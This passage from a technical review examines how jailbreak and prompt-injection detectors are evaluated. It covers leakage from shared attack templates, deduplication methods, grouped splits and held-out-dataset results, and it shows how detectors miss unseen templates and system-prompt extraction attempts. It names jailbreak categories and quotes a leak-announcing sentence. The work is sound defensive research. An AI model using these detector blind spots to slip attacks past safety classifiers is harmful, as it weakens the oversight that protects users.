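With five prompts per template, fewer than 0.2% of test prompts use a template that the classifier hasn't seen. Holding out half the data raises this to only about 6%. The same formula applies to requests that appear in several templates, and to exact copies. If a developer kept all four copies of each JailBreakV-28K text and held out 20% of the rows, a test row would have a 99.2% chance of having an identical row in training.

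Real collections of attack prompts mix reused templates with one-off prompts. Suppose 800 of 1,000 attacks come from 160 templates with five prompts each, and the other 200 are unique. If the test set is chosen at random, about 80% of its attacks will use a template that also appears in the training set. A detector that catches 99% of these familiar attacks and 70% of new ones would have a measured detection rate of about 93%. Collecting more prompts in the same way would make this figure more precise, but no closer to the 70% detection rate on new attacks.

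### Which datasets share requests

Luo and colleagues built JailBreakV-28K from RedTeam-2K, their own dataset of 2,000 harmful requests. They turned these requests into jailbreaks using 78 templates shared online and several other attack methods, such as adding an optimized string of characters or rewriting the request in persuasive language. This produced 89,940 prompts, and they kept the 5,000 that worked on the most models.

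About half of RedTeam-2K comes from older datasets, including AdvBench, BeaverTails and Anthropic's hh-rlhf. The same request can therefore appear in AdvBench, in RedTeam-2K and, inside a template, in JailBreakV-28K.

JailbreakBench also includes requests from older sets. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) report in *JailbreakBench* that 18 of its 100 harmful requests come from AdvBench, 27 come from HarmBench or the competition that preceded it, and the other 55 are original. A classifier trained on AdvBench and HarmBench may therefore have already seen up to 45 of the test requests. Each row has a field naming its source, so a developer can remove the reused ones. StrongREJECT, a set of 313 forbidden prompts, overlaps less with older sets. According to *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), about 70% of its prompts are new and about 10% come from AdvBench.

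These connections can undermine a test that looks strict. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, trained jailbreak detectors on four datasets and tested them on five others. The training datasets included JailBreakV-28K and the test datasets included RedTeam-2K and AdvBench, so the detectors had trained on jailbreaks built from some of the test requests.

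Despite the overlap, all five of the team's classifiers based on word and character frequencies had an F1 below 0.43 on this test, where flagging every prompt would have scored 0.985. The classifiers may have learned to recognize the templates, which the bare requests in the test lack.

Majhi and colleagues also report an F1 of 0.997 for a fine-tuned Gemma model on the same test. They trained this version on a random 70% of all nine datasets, including the five in the test. Unless they removed the shared rows, about 70% of the test prompts were in the training data. Their leakage check compared prompt hashes within the random split, so it would not have detected this overlap or any shared templates.

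Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation also leaks when datasets share content, because holding out one dataset leaves the copies in the others in training. Fomin found that 10.5% of his benchmark consisted of exact duplicates across datasets, all of them benign. LODO does not eliminate this leakage, although he writes that it does, so his LODO scores on benign prompts may be slightly too high. Holding out related datasets together solves the problem. Fomin did this for Gandalf and Mosscap, two collections of attempts to extract a password, because he had given both the same system prompt.

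### Published duplicate counts

AdvBench has the best-documented duplication. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) compared every pair of AdvBench requests and counted a request as duplicated if its similarity to any other reached a chosen threshold. More than 45% of the requests were duplicated at a threshold of 0.95, and over 11% at 0.99, where the requests are almost exact copies.

The result depends heavily on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, about 89% of AdvBench counted as duplicated, but short commands about crime can resemble each other without being requests for the same thing. To check for this, Golchin and Wetter ran the same test on equally large samples of GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Only about 6% of the sample matched to AdvBench in size was duplicated at 0.85, so AdvBench is unusually repetitive. HarmBench is much less repetitive, with 16% duplicated,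 compared with 3.5% of its GSM8K sample.

The largest count of duplicates among prompt injections comes from *SoK* (2026), which merged public collections into a corpus of 868,374 records. Deduplication removed 423,876 of them (48.8%), and most of the duplication was in two sources. Some of the removed records were not exact copies but used the same template with a different request, because the researchers compared only the template when they could separate it from the request. They identified 63,529 distinct templates in the corpus.

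*Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026), a study of a filter for prompt injections, used a looser definition of duplication on a smaller corpus. Its 25,000 prompts formed 21,807 groups of near-copies. The study kept each group on one side of every split and resampled whole groups to compute its error bars. Resampling prompts individually would have made the error bars too narrow, because ten near-copies carry little more information than one prompt.

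Benign prompts repeat too. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) examined 13,197 user prompts from WildChat and found that 5.8% were duplicates by exact matching, or 31.3% if small differences were allowed. If near-copies of the benign test prompts are in the training data, the measured false positive rate will be too low.

Most other public collections appear to have no published counts of near-duplicates or templates. These include several that are routinely used in detector papers, such as deepset's prompt injections. There also seems to be no systematic audit of where the prompts in the common safety datasets came from.

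In *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026) traced the origins of 128 datasets used to compare time series classification methods. The training and test data were not independent in 41 of them, 17 because of identical series and 24 because of how the split handled shared sources, such as recordings of the same person. Another 65 lacked the information needed to check for shared sources. Safety datasets may have a different rate of leakage, but missing records would make them just as hard to audit.

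### What each detection tool misses

Text hashing finds exact copies of prompts by standardizing details such as capitalization and spacing, then comparing a short fingerprint computed from each prompt. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, uses SHA-256 fingerprints. The method is fast and gives practically no false matches, but it misses a copy if even one word has changed, because that changes the fingerprint.

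MinHash finds prompts with similar wording. It breaks each prompt into short overlapping pieces called shingles, for example every run of five characters. It measures similarity by the Jaccard index, which is the number of shingles two prompts share divided by the number that occur in either. To save time, MinHash applies many hash functions to each prompt's shingles and keeps only the smallest value from each function. For each function, the chance that two prompts have the same smallest value equals their Jaccard index.

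Locality-sensitive hashing then splits these values into bands and compares only prompts that match on every value in at least one band. With 16 bands of 8 values, it finds 95% of pairs with a Jaccard index of 0.8, but also 6% of pairs with an index of 0.5. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* therefore calculated the exact index for each candidate pair before grouping the prompts.

MinHash catches a shared template only if the template is much longer than the requests inserted into it. If two prompts share a template of T characters but contain unrelated requests of R characters each, their Jaccard index is roughly T/(T + 2R). To reach 0.8, a common cut-off, the template must be at least eight times as long as each request. With requests of 80 characters, a template of 2,000 characters gives an index of 0.93, but one of 200 characters gives only 0.56. When the same 80-character request appears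 in two unrelated 2,000-character templates, the index is about 0.02, so MinHash will miss the shared request.

Another approach measures how much of a test prompt appears in a single training text. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) removed a test prompt if more than half of its tokens (words or parts of words) were in eight-token sequences that also occurred in one message from a chat model's training data. This can catch a bare test request that appears inside a long training jailbreak, which the Jaccard index misses, but not a long test jailbreak that contains a request from training. It also matched some short harmful prompts to harmless ones. The study removed a whole template if any prompt using it overlapped, which eliminated 18 of 114 templates.

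Detecting paraphrases requires embeddings, which represent each text as a vector so that texts with similar meanings are close together. *DecomposeRL* (2026), a study of fact-checking, added embeddings because MinHash missed paraphrased claims. There is no standard threshold for how similar two texts must be to count as duplicates. *DecomposeRL* used a similarity of 0.70 to remove repetition within its training data and 0.90 to remove matches with its test data, while *Fine-T2I* (2026), which describes a dataset for image generators, used 0.8.

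Embeddings can also group prompts that need different labels. JailbreakBench pairs each harmful request with a benign one on the same topic. Keeping such a pair on the same side of a split is harmless, but deleting one as a duplicate would remove a useful test of false positives. Conversely, a long template can dominate the vector and hide the fact that two prompts contain the same request.

Developers can find shared templates and requests directly by using a language model to split each jailbreak prompt into its template and its request. They can then compare the templates with each other and the requests with each other, using any of the methods above. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tested the splitting step on jailbreaks from JailBreakV-28K combined with requests from HarmBench. GPT-4o-mini split the prompts correctly in 95% of cases and GPT-4o in 98%. The errors came from refusals and partly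 extracted requests.

The last tool is a classifier trained to name the dataset each prompt came from. It learns features that identify a source, such as the "Subject" and "Body" labels in every prompt from LLMail, a collection of email attacks. Fomin's version identified the correct dataset for 96.6% of prompts. If some datasets contain only attacks and others only benign prompts, a detector can use these features as a shortcut to the label. But the tool doesn't find duplicates, and high accuracy may only mean that the datasets cover different topics.

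### How to make a grouped split

A grouped split puts related prompts together in either the training set or the test set. This must include prompts that are related only through other prompts. Suppose prompt A uses template 1 with request X, prompt B uses template 1 with request Y, and prompt C uses template 2 with request Y. A and C share neither a template nor a request, but both are related to B, so all three belong in the same set.

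Goehausen and Sousa describe a version based on parent prompts and MinHash. Extended to templates and requests, the procedure is:

1. Give every row an identifier for its exact text, template, request and parent prompt, as far as these are known.
2. Link any two rows that share an identifier. Also link near-duplicates, for example those with a Jaccard index of at least 0.8 or an embedding similarity above a chosen threshold.
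3. Put each row in its own group. Go through the links one at a time and, whenever a link connects two different groups, merge them. This is the union-find algorithm, and it handles chains automatically.
4. Assign whole groups to folds, starting with the largest. Put each group in the fold where it best preserves equal sizes and the same share of attacks.
5. Check that no identifier or near-duplicate link crosses between folds. Report the number of groups and the size of the largest.

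Balancing the share of attacks across folds matters when comparing a grouped split with a random one. Goehausen and Sousa first used grouped folds without balancing them, and found that the differences between folds distorted their estimate of leakage. They also warn that if the tools find no related rows, the grouped split is just another random one. Equal scores on the two splits would then be no evidence about relationships that the tools missed.

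Developers should use the same groups for every inner split, including the splits used to choose settings and thresholds. Otherwise they may choose a setting that works well only on templates that appear in the training data.

If a dataset combines many requests with many templates, the procedure will put nearly every row in one group, because chains of shared templates and requests connect them. The developer can instead split the templates and the requests separately. Suppose every request appears in every template, and the developer reserves 20% of each for testing. The test set then contains the 4% of rows whose template and request are both reserved, and the training set contains the 64% where neither is. The remaining 32% combine a training template with a reserved request or the reverse, so they can't be used for training or for the strict test.

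*The Model's Tell* (2026) tested a detector of attempts to extract confidential text from a model. The hardest test split combined protected content and attack templates that were both absent from training. Rows where only the template or only the request is new can serve as two additional test sets, and comparing their results would show which of the two gives a detector more trouble.

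## Experiments that change only the data split

Researchers can measure how much a random split inflates a detector's score by training the detector twice on the same collection of prompts, once with a random split and once with all prompts from a particular dataset, attack template or jailbreak category held out. The drop between the two scores combines the effects of leakage and source shift, and its size depends on what the researchers hold out.

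### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin published a large experiment of this kind in February 2026. He collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, 47% of them attacks, and trained linear probes on four language models. Each probe was a logistic regression on the model's internal activations near the end of the prompt. He scored the probes with ordinary five-fold cross-validation and with leave-one-dataset-out evaluation (LODO). LODO had 17 rounds because he treated two related datasets as one.

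| Language model | Cross-validated AUROC | LODO AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

All four models get almost the same score under cross-validation. The smallest Qwen model scores slightly higher than Llama under cross-validation but eight points lower under LODO.

A conventional test set doesn't reveal the problem either. Six of the datasets have official test sets, on which the Llama probe's AUROC was 0.997. Its accuracy on these datasets was usually much lower when the one being tested was left out of training entirely.

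| Dataset | Accuracy on official test set | Accuracy with dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (injections and benign prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and benign prompts) | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron (ordinary office emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset (injections and benign prompts) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
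| SafeGuard (injections and benign prompts) | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different prompts from each dataset, so small gaps between them are weak evidence of a real difference. Deepset's test set has only 116 prompts, so the standard error of its accuracy is 3.7 points, which is larger than Deepset's gap.

LODO accuracy is also hard to predict from the type of attack. AdvBench and HarmBench are both lists of harmful requests, yet the Llama probe caught 90.8% of one and 42.8% of the other. Accuracy depends on the language model too. On InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in the output of software tools, the probe caught 98.9% of attacks with Llama and none with the smallest Qwen model.

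This variation makes the pooled score less certain than it looks. Fomin gives a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the Llama probe's LODO AUROC, but that interval only accounts for the sampling of prompts. The evidence for how the probe would perform on another new dataset is 17 results, with an average accuracy of 80.6% and a standard deviation of 16 points, so the standard error of the average is about 4 points.

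### Is the gap leakage or source shift?

Fomin found no attack that appeared in two datasets, so exact copies did not raise his LODO scores on attacks. But he looked for duplicates only between datasets, not within them, so leakage could still have inflated the cross-validated scores. Some of his datasets reuse text. BIPIA, for example, consists mostly of attacks made by inserting instructions into emails, code and tables.

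Source shift is still probably the main cause. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of Enron emails when it had trained on other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it had not. Copied emails could explain some of that difference, but a simpler explanation is the mix of emails left in the training data. Without Enron, many of those emails are attacks from BIPIA and LLMail, so the probe may learn to associate emails with attacks. LODO therefore removes familiar prompts and also changes what the probe learns from the remaining data.

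LLMail shows a similar effect. Accuracy on LLMail rose by 9.9 points when Fomin left all three datasets of indirect injections out of training instead of LLMail alone. Training on the other two had made the probe worse at detecting LLMail's attacks. The InjecAgent result also points to source shift. InjecAgent's duplicates are the same for every language model, so they can't explain why one probe transfers to the dataset and another fails completely.

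Cross-validation with grouped folds on the same data would separate leakage from source shift. The drop from random to grouped folds would estimate the leakage, and the further drop to LODO would estimate the source shift. Fomin did not run this comparison, so his gap between random folds and LODO is only an upper limit on the contribution of leakage.

Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only attacks or only benign prompts, so a classifier can easily predict the label by recognizing the source. Accuracy still fell on five datasets that contain both classes, by a weighted average of 12.5 points (range 3.4 to 22.2). Adding BIPIA, which is 95% attacks, more than triples the average drop to 41.1 points.

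### How the scoring affects the gap

The pooled LODO AUROC compares attacks scored by one classifier with benign prompts scored by another, which is a weakness because the two classifiers' scores may not be on the same scale. Suppose two classifiers each have an AUROC of 0.92 on their own test sets, as in the earlier example where attacks score two standard deviations higher on average. If one classifier's scores are all 1.5 standard deviations higher than the other's, pooling two equally large test sets lowers the AUROC to 0.87, although neither ranking has changed.

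Some of Fomin's gap may come from this effect. Cross-validation also pools scores from five classifiers, but those classifiers share most of their training data, so their scores should have similar scales. The AUROC within a single dataset avoids the problem, though it can be computed only for datasets with both classes. For the Llama probe, it ranges from 0.655 on BIPIA to 0.994 on SafeGuard, so the probe ranks examples poorly within some datasets.

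An appendix on thresholds helps distinguish poor rankings from shifted scores. For each mixed dataset, Fomin found the threshold that maximized F1 when that dataset was left out. The thresholds ranged from 0.01 on BIPIA and Deepset to 0.73 on Jayavibhav. BIPIA's low threshold is expected because flagging every prompt there would give an F1 of 0.976. Only 37% of Deepset's prompts are attacks, so its low threshold suggests that many attacks scored far below 0.5. Using the default threshold of 0.5 instead lowers F1 on Deepset by eight points.

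Jayavibhav has the largest accuracy gap in the table above, but tuning the threshold raises its F1 by less than one point. The probe separates Jayavibhav's attacks from its benign prompts poorly at any threshold. Across all datasets combined, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 raises F1 from 0.793 to 0.848. A deployer could not count on this gain, because Fomin chose the threshold using the test labels.

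He also used LODO accuracy to choose which layer of each language model to read, so the LODO scores benefit from some selection on the test data. The effect could be sizable, since accuracy on Llama ranged from 71.6% to 82.3% across seven combinations of layer and token position. The main results use the final layer, at 81.8%. Choosing the layer without the test results would probably have widened the gap.

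### Shortcut features and seven attempted fixes

If the probes rely on features that identify a dataset, removing those features might help them generalize. Fomin looked for such features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of mostly inactive features, each ideally representing one concept. The classifier that predicts a prompt's source dataset reached its 96.6% accuracy using these features. It reached 89.1% using the raw activations, and random guessing would reach about 6%.

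He then retrained the attack detector, leaving out one dataset at a time, and tracked how each feature's weight changed. He called a feature a shortcut if its weight ever fell below half its original value or changed sign. By this definition, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts. The cutoff is arbitrary, and other values give from 7 to 28 shortcuts.

Removing the 14 features lowered the average AUROC on the mixed datasets under LODO only from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin concludes that other features carry the same information, and he does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

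He also tried seven methods meant to help a classifier generalize to new sources, six on Llama and one on Gemma.

| Method | Change in LODO result, in points |
|---|---|
| Train against a second network that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
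| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance attacks and benign prompts within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Set shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

None of these comes close to closing the gap. The changes appear to be measured in accuracy, while the headline gap is in AUROC, so the two are not strictly comparable. The tests were also limited. Fomin says his tuning was not exhaustive, and his standard probe already balanced the two classes overall.

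Removing the directions that identify the dataset lowered accuracy by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02 points on average, so the loss was specific to the dataset directions. Those directions must also carry information about attacks. Removing them raised accuracy on LLMail by 21.4 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. A developer therefore can't simply delete the information about a prompt's source and keep the information about whether it is an attack.

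### How the probe compares with released guards

Fomin ran several released guards on the same prompts. At a threshold of 0.5, his probe flagged 6.8% of benign prompts while Meta's PromptGuard 2 flagged 0.4%, so he also compared detection rates at matched false-positive rates.

| Detector | FPR | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Password extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
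| PromptGuard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |

The probe does better than Llama Guard 3 on everything except plain harmful requests, which Llama Guard is built to catch. But PromptGuard 2 does better than the probe on three of the four categories. This contradicts the claim in the paper's list of contributions that the probe leads PromptGuard 2 on indirect injections at a matched FPR.

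The comparison is also uneven because the probe never trained on the dataset it was scored on, while the guards' developers may have used some of these public datasets. PromptGuard 2's perfect score on password extraction may also be misleading. Every prompt in that category begins with the same system prompt about a secret password, and the guard may be reacting to that text.

Two more detectors made opposite errors. ProtectAI's detector flagged 4.2% of benign prompts but caught none of the harmful requests and only 8% of indirect injections. Deepset's caught nearly every attack but flagged 82.4% of benign prompts. Fomin also used Llama 3.1 8B as a judge, with four differently worded instructions. Its detection rate for indirect injections ranged from 11% to 93%, and the instruction with the highest rate also flagged 18.9% of benign prompts. Reporting only the best wording amounts to choosing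 an operating point, just as tuning a threshold does.

### Holding out several sources at once

Majhi and colleagues ran a harsher test, in which they trained on four sources and tested on five others. They also evaluated the same kinds of classifier on a random split of all nine sources, where the training and test data shared every source but no prompt text. Recall is fairer to compare than F1 because 97% of the prompts in the test on new sources are attacks.

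| Classifier | Recall, random split | Recall, new sources |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest on word and character frequencies | 94.1% | 6.0% |
| LightGBM on word and character frequencies | 95.9% | 26.0% |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 95.5% | 47.9% |
| Fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B | 97.1% | 66.5% |

The classifiers differ by three points on the random split but by 60 on new sources. LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, flagged about 3% of benign prompts in both tests, so its decline on new sources came almost entirely from missed attacks. Gemma missed more attacks on new sources and also flagged more benign prompts. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 22% of the 100 benign prompts from new sources, compared with 2.5% on the random split.

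A small experiment in the appendix shows how testing on a random split favors models that rely on source-specific vocabulary. The team trained a logistic regression on the most informative words and word pairs and varied how many it could use. Raising the limit from 500 to 20,000 increased F1 on the random split from 0.935 to 0.962 but lowered it on the new sources from 0.392 to 0.303. A developer who tuned this setting on the random split would have chosen the version that generalized worse.

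Much of the drop occurs because the training sources consist largely of long jailbreaks, while the new ones are mostly short, direct requests for harmful content. A company might reasonably use separate detectors for the two. The experiment shows that a high score on one kind of prompt is weak evidence of a high score on the other, but the drop on new jailbreaks should be smaller than the one measured here.

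When Majhi and colleagues kept this test but trained on a random mix of all nine sources, Gemma's F1 rose from 0.795 to the 0.997 mentioned earlier, and DeBERTa's rose from 0.645 to 0.969. That mix probably contained most of the test prompts, so the gains combine the effects of training on the same source and training on the exact prompts.

The same problem affects the paper's most encouraging result. Mamba-130M, a small non-transformer language model, had an F1 of 0.981 on the new sources, which the team attributes to its ability to capture an attack's meaning. But they used the same trained Mamba in every test, and its training data included the mixed jailbreak set and obfuscated copies of it, so the five sources were probably not new to the model. Mamba also flagged 42 of the 100 benign prompts, which hardly affects F1 because 97% of the test prompts are attacks.

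### Moving a detector to another dataset

In a related design, researchers train a detector on one dataset and apply it unchanged to another. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) does this for all 12 ordered pairs of four datasets. WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak contain single prompts, BeaverTails contains questions with answers, and TomGibbs contains attacks disguised with simple word-substitution ciphers.

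Both detectors used a text encoder fine-tuned to separate harmful from benign inputs in the source dataset. One applied a logistic regression to the encoder's output. The other compared each input with prototypes, the centers of clusters of harmful and benign examples. The table shows their average results over the four datasets for the ordinary tests and over the 12 pairs for the transfers.

| Detector | FPR, same dataset | FPR, other dataset | Missed attacks, same dataset | Missed attacks, other dataset |
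|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 9.2% | 47.3% | 7.6% | 16.7% |
| Prototypes | 9.0% | 32.6% | 11.1% | 26.1% |

Logistic regression is a better detector than the prototype method on familiar data, but its false-positive rate rises fivefold on other datasets. If false alarms and missed attacks count equally, its average error rises from 8.4% on familiar data to 32.0% on other datasets, while the prototype method's rises from 10.0% to 29.3%. Choosing between them by testing only on familiar data would therefore select logistic regression, which transfers slightly worse.

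Each detector kept the threshold chosen on its source dataset, so these errors come from both a badly placed threshold and poorer ranking. The datasets also define harm differently. A BeaverTails label depends on the answer as well as the question, so a detector trained only on prompts is tested on a different task.

Changing the format of the test examples can have a large effect even when the dataset stays the same. Qiu and Li trained the logistic regression on complete TomGibbs prompts, and it flagged 10.7% of benign test examples. When they replayed the same examples as conversations and checked them after each turn, it flagged every benign conversation at least once. Repeated checks create more chances for a false alarm. Leakage can't explain the difference, because the training data was the same.

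### New templates or new content

The designs so far change the data source, so they can't isolate template leakage. *The Model's Tell* comes closer, because its training and test attacks come from the same two collections. It tests detectors for attempts to make a language model reveal its hidden system prompt. The researchers set aside 30% of 212 system prompts and 30% of 83 attack templates so they could test new system prompts, new templates and new combinations of both.

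The table compares several detectors by their AUROC, averaged over 11 language models. Each detector reads the probabilities a language model gives to a short piece of text. One uses the last 20 tokens of the user's input. Another appends the opening words of the protected system prompt and uses those. A third appends a sentence announcing a leak, such as "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt".

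| New in the test | End of the input | Opening of protected text | Sentence announcing a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.974 | 0.934 | 0.983 |
| System prompts | 0.971 | 0.916 | 0.977 |
| Attack templates | 0.764 | 0.902 | 0.973 |
| Both | 0.753 | 0.894 | 0.966 |

New system prompts made almost no difference to the detector that reads the end of the input, but new templates lowered its score by 21 points. On Llama 4 Scout, its AUROC fell from 0.983 to 0.557, little better than chance. The researchers chose the held-out templates at random from the same pool, so source shift probably doesn't explain the drop. Among these experiments, this result is the clearest sign that templates shared between training and test data can, on their own, make a weak detector look excellent.

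The random split also ranks the detectors in the wrong order. The input-based detector scores four points higher than the one that uses the protected text on the random split, but 14 points lower on new templates. The detector with the announced leak loses only one point, so how much template leakage inflates a detector's score depends heavily on which features it uses.

That detector does worse when the test attacks differ more from the training attacks. The researchers trained it on attacks that ask for the system prompt word for word and tested it on attacks that ask for a translation or another indirect version. Its average AUROC with new templates and new system prompts was 0.939, compared with 0.995 when they also trained it on indirect attacks. The benign examples are also easy to distinguish from attacks, because they are all factual questions from the public collection Natural Questions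 and look nothing like a request to translate or summarize earlier text.

### New categories and families of attack

Some researchers hold out an entire type of attack and find almost no drop in performance. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, on jailbreaks shared online. It caught an average of 98.3% of jailbreaks over 30 random splits. They then held out each of five categories of jailbreak in turn.

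| Category held out | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|
| Posing as a superior model | 100% |
| Claiming administrator ("sudo") access | 100% |
| Character role-play | 96% |
| Simulating a jailbroken model | 96% |
| Appealing to ethics | 92% |

These results suggest that BERT learned something common to different jailbreaks, but the categories overlap. The first, second and fourth all belong to a broader group that Hawkins and colleagues call privilege escalation, so training always included prompts closely related to the test prompts. BERT scored lowest on the category they consider most distinct.

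The category labels are also uncertain, because Hawkins and colleagues categorized a small set of prompts by hand and labeled the rest with classifiers that were just over 80% accurate. A mislabeled role-play prompt could therefore remain in the training data when the other role-play prompts were held out for testing. The researchers also expanded the data by translating prompts into Spanish and back and by replacing words with synonyms. Unless they kept each prompt and its altered versions on the same side of the split, a paraphrase of a test prompt could appear in the training data.

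*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest apparent counterexample to Fomin's finding. Its system, AdvGuard, looks for attempts to extract a system prompt over several queries. It checks each query individually with a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, then links similar queries from the same session in a graph and classifies the pattern of links. When the team left out each family of attacks in turn, AdvGuard caught an average of 99.98% of the unseen attacks with no false positives.

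AdvGuard did worse in the paper's other tests. On mixed traffic from four attack families and five kinds of benign use, it caught between 91.1% and 100% of attacks and flagged up to 3.4% of benign traffic. An unseen family should be at least as hard as a familiar one, so the two tests must differ in something besides the attacks.

Shared benign data could explain the result. If the benign queries in the training and test sets came from the same workloads, the classifier could learn what that traffic looks like and flag everything else. It would then catch any new family of attacks without having learned what makes a query an attack, and it would produce few false alarms until the benign traffic changed. The lack of false positives is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Leaving a benign workload out of training along with each attack family would test this directly.

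Another, more favorable explanation is that the graph classifier can't memorize a template, because it uses the similarity and links between queries but not their words. Attackers who keep rephrasing the same request may leave a similar pattern whichever method they use. Even so, the result has little bearing on other detectors, because all the attack families share the goal of extracting a system prompt. The test also covers AdvGuard's first stage only if the team retrained the DeBERTa model without the held-out family each time.

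The table puts the designs side by side. For AdvGuard, the familiar test is the one on mixed traffic.

| Experiment | What is new in the test | Measure | Familiar test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fomin, Llama 3.1 8B | One dataset | AUROC | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Fomin, Qwen 3.5 2B | One dataset | AUROC | 0.998 | 0.829 |
| Majhi and colleagues, LightGBM | Five sources | Recall | 95.9% | 26.0% |
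| Majhi and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | Five sources | Recall | 97.1% | 66.5% |
| Qiu and Li, logistic regression | Dataset | FPR | 9.2% | 47.3% |
| *The Model's Tell*, end of the input | System prompts | AUROC | 0.974 | 0.971 |
| *The Model's Tell*, end of the input | Attack templates | AUROC | 0.974 | 0.764 |
| *The Model's Tell*, announced leak | Both | AUROC | 0.983 | 0.966 |
| Hawkins and colleagues, BERT | Jailbreak category | Recall | 98.3% | 92–100% |
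| Nayan and colleagues, AdvGuard | Attack family | Recall | 91.1–100% | 99.98% |

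## Re-running published detectors with other seeds and other benign traffic

Researchers can also test a published score by running the detector's released code with a different random seed, or by setting its threshold on different benign prompts. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues did both in *Beyond AUROC* (November 2026). Across four language models and twelve families of jailbreak, they tested four detectors that read signals inside a language model: MTK (which they studied most closely), GradSafe, HiddenDetect and a linear probe. For comparison, they added a filter based on perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model.

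### How MTK uses reference prompts

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, presented MTK as a detector that needs no jailbreaks for training. It compares each new prompt with a bank of 1,600 reference prompts, half benign and half openly harmful:

1. Run the new prompt through the language model and record the activations at its last token in each layer.
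2. In each layer, sort all 1,600 reference prompts by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt.
3. Find the ten nearest benign reference prompts and average their positions in the sorted list.
4. Put these averages in order, one per layer, and use an anomaly detector to score how unusual the sequence is for a benign prompt.
5. Flag the prompt if the anomaly score exceeds the threshold.

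If the ten nearest references are all benign, the average position is 5.5. If three harmful references are nearer than any benign one, it rises to 8.5. A prompt's score therefore depends on which references happen to be in the bank.

Zhang and colleagues reported a mean AUROC of 0.940 over ten attacks and four language models. They averaged three runs, and the standard deviation rounds to zero for most results. The runs probably shared one bank of reference prompts, because changing the bank visibly affected the results of the paper's other tests. With reference prompts from other sources, the AUROC on Llama 2 averaged 0.880, with a standard deviation of 0.034.

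The size of the reference bank also affected the results. On three attacks against Llama 2, average AUROC was 0.938 with the default 800 prompts per class, 0.912 with 1,200 and 0.906 with 1,600. More references should not make the detector worse, so the default bank may have scored well by chance.

### Where the released seeds rank

MTK's released code sets a different seed for each language model. The seed determines the reference bank, the sample of attacks in the test and the random choices in the anomaly detector. Tehabsim and colleagues re-ran the code with seeds 0 to 49, adding the released seed where it fell outside that range. The released seed ranked second of 50 by mean AUROC on Llama 2 and first on Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna.

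If the developers had picked a seed arbitrarily, it would have a 2% chance of ranking first and a 4% chance of ranking in the top two. If the four ranks were independent, the chance of doing this well on all four models would be about 1 in 3 million.

The four comparisons are not independent, because they use the same 50 seeds and the same pools of prompts. A seed that draws an easy sample of attacks will probably score well on several models. If few of seeds 0 to 49 draw such samples, the released seeds will tend to rank high on all the models. However strong this dependence is, the joint chance cannot exceed 2%, the chance of ranking first on a single model. Arbitrary choice is therefore an unlikely explanation.

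Tehabsim and colleagues do not infer a motive. The developers may have tried many seeds and kept the best, or fixed the seeds early and then tuned other settings to suit them. In either case, the released seeds' scores would be optimistic.

Choosing the best seed probably raises the reported AUROC only slightly, because mean AUROC varied little between seeds and the best of 50 independent runs scores only about 2.25 standard deviations above their average. Some of the best run's lead may also come from an easier sample of attacks, which would not improve the detector's performance in deployment.

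Kramár and colleagues also selected seeds, but they said so and kept the test data separate. The probes they selected fit both the validation data and the test data better, so part of their lead was real. The ranking of MTK's seeds can't show whether the top seeds' lead is real, because each seed's score comes from the same run that determines its rank.

### One attack family goes from 0% to 100%

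MTK's averages are stable across seeds, but the attacks it catches vary widely. On Mistral, with a 5% FPR budget, MTK caught every prompt in the SAA attack family when run with the released seed. Across the 50 seeds, its detection rate for that family ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 30.3%.

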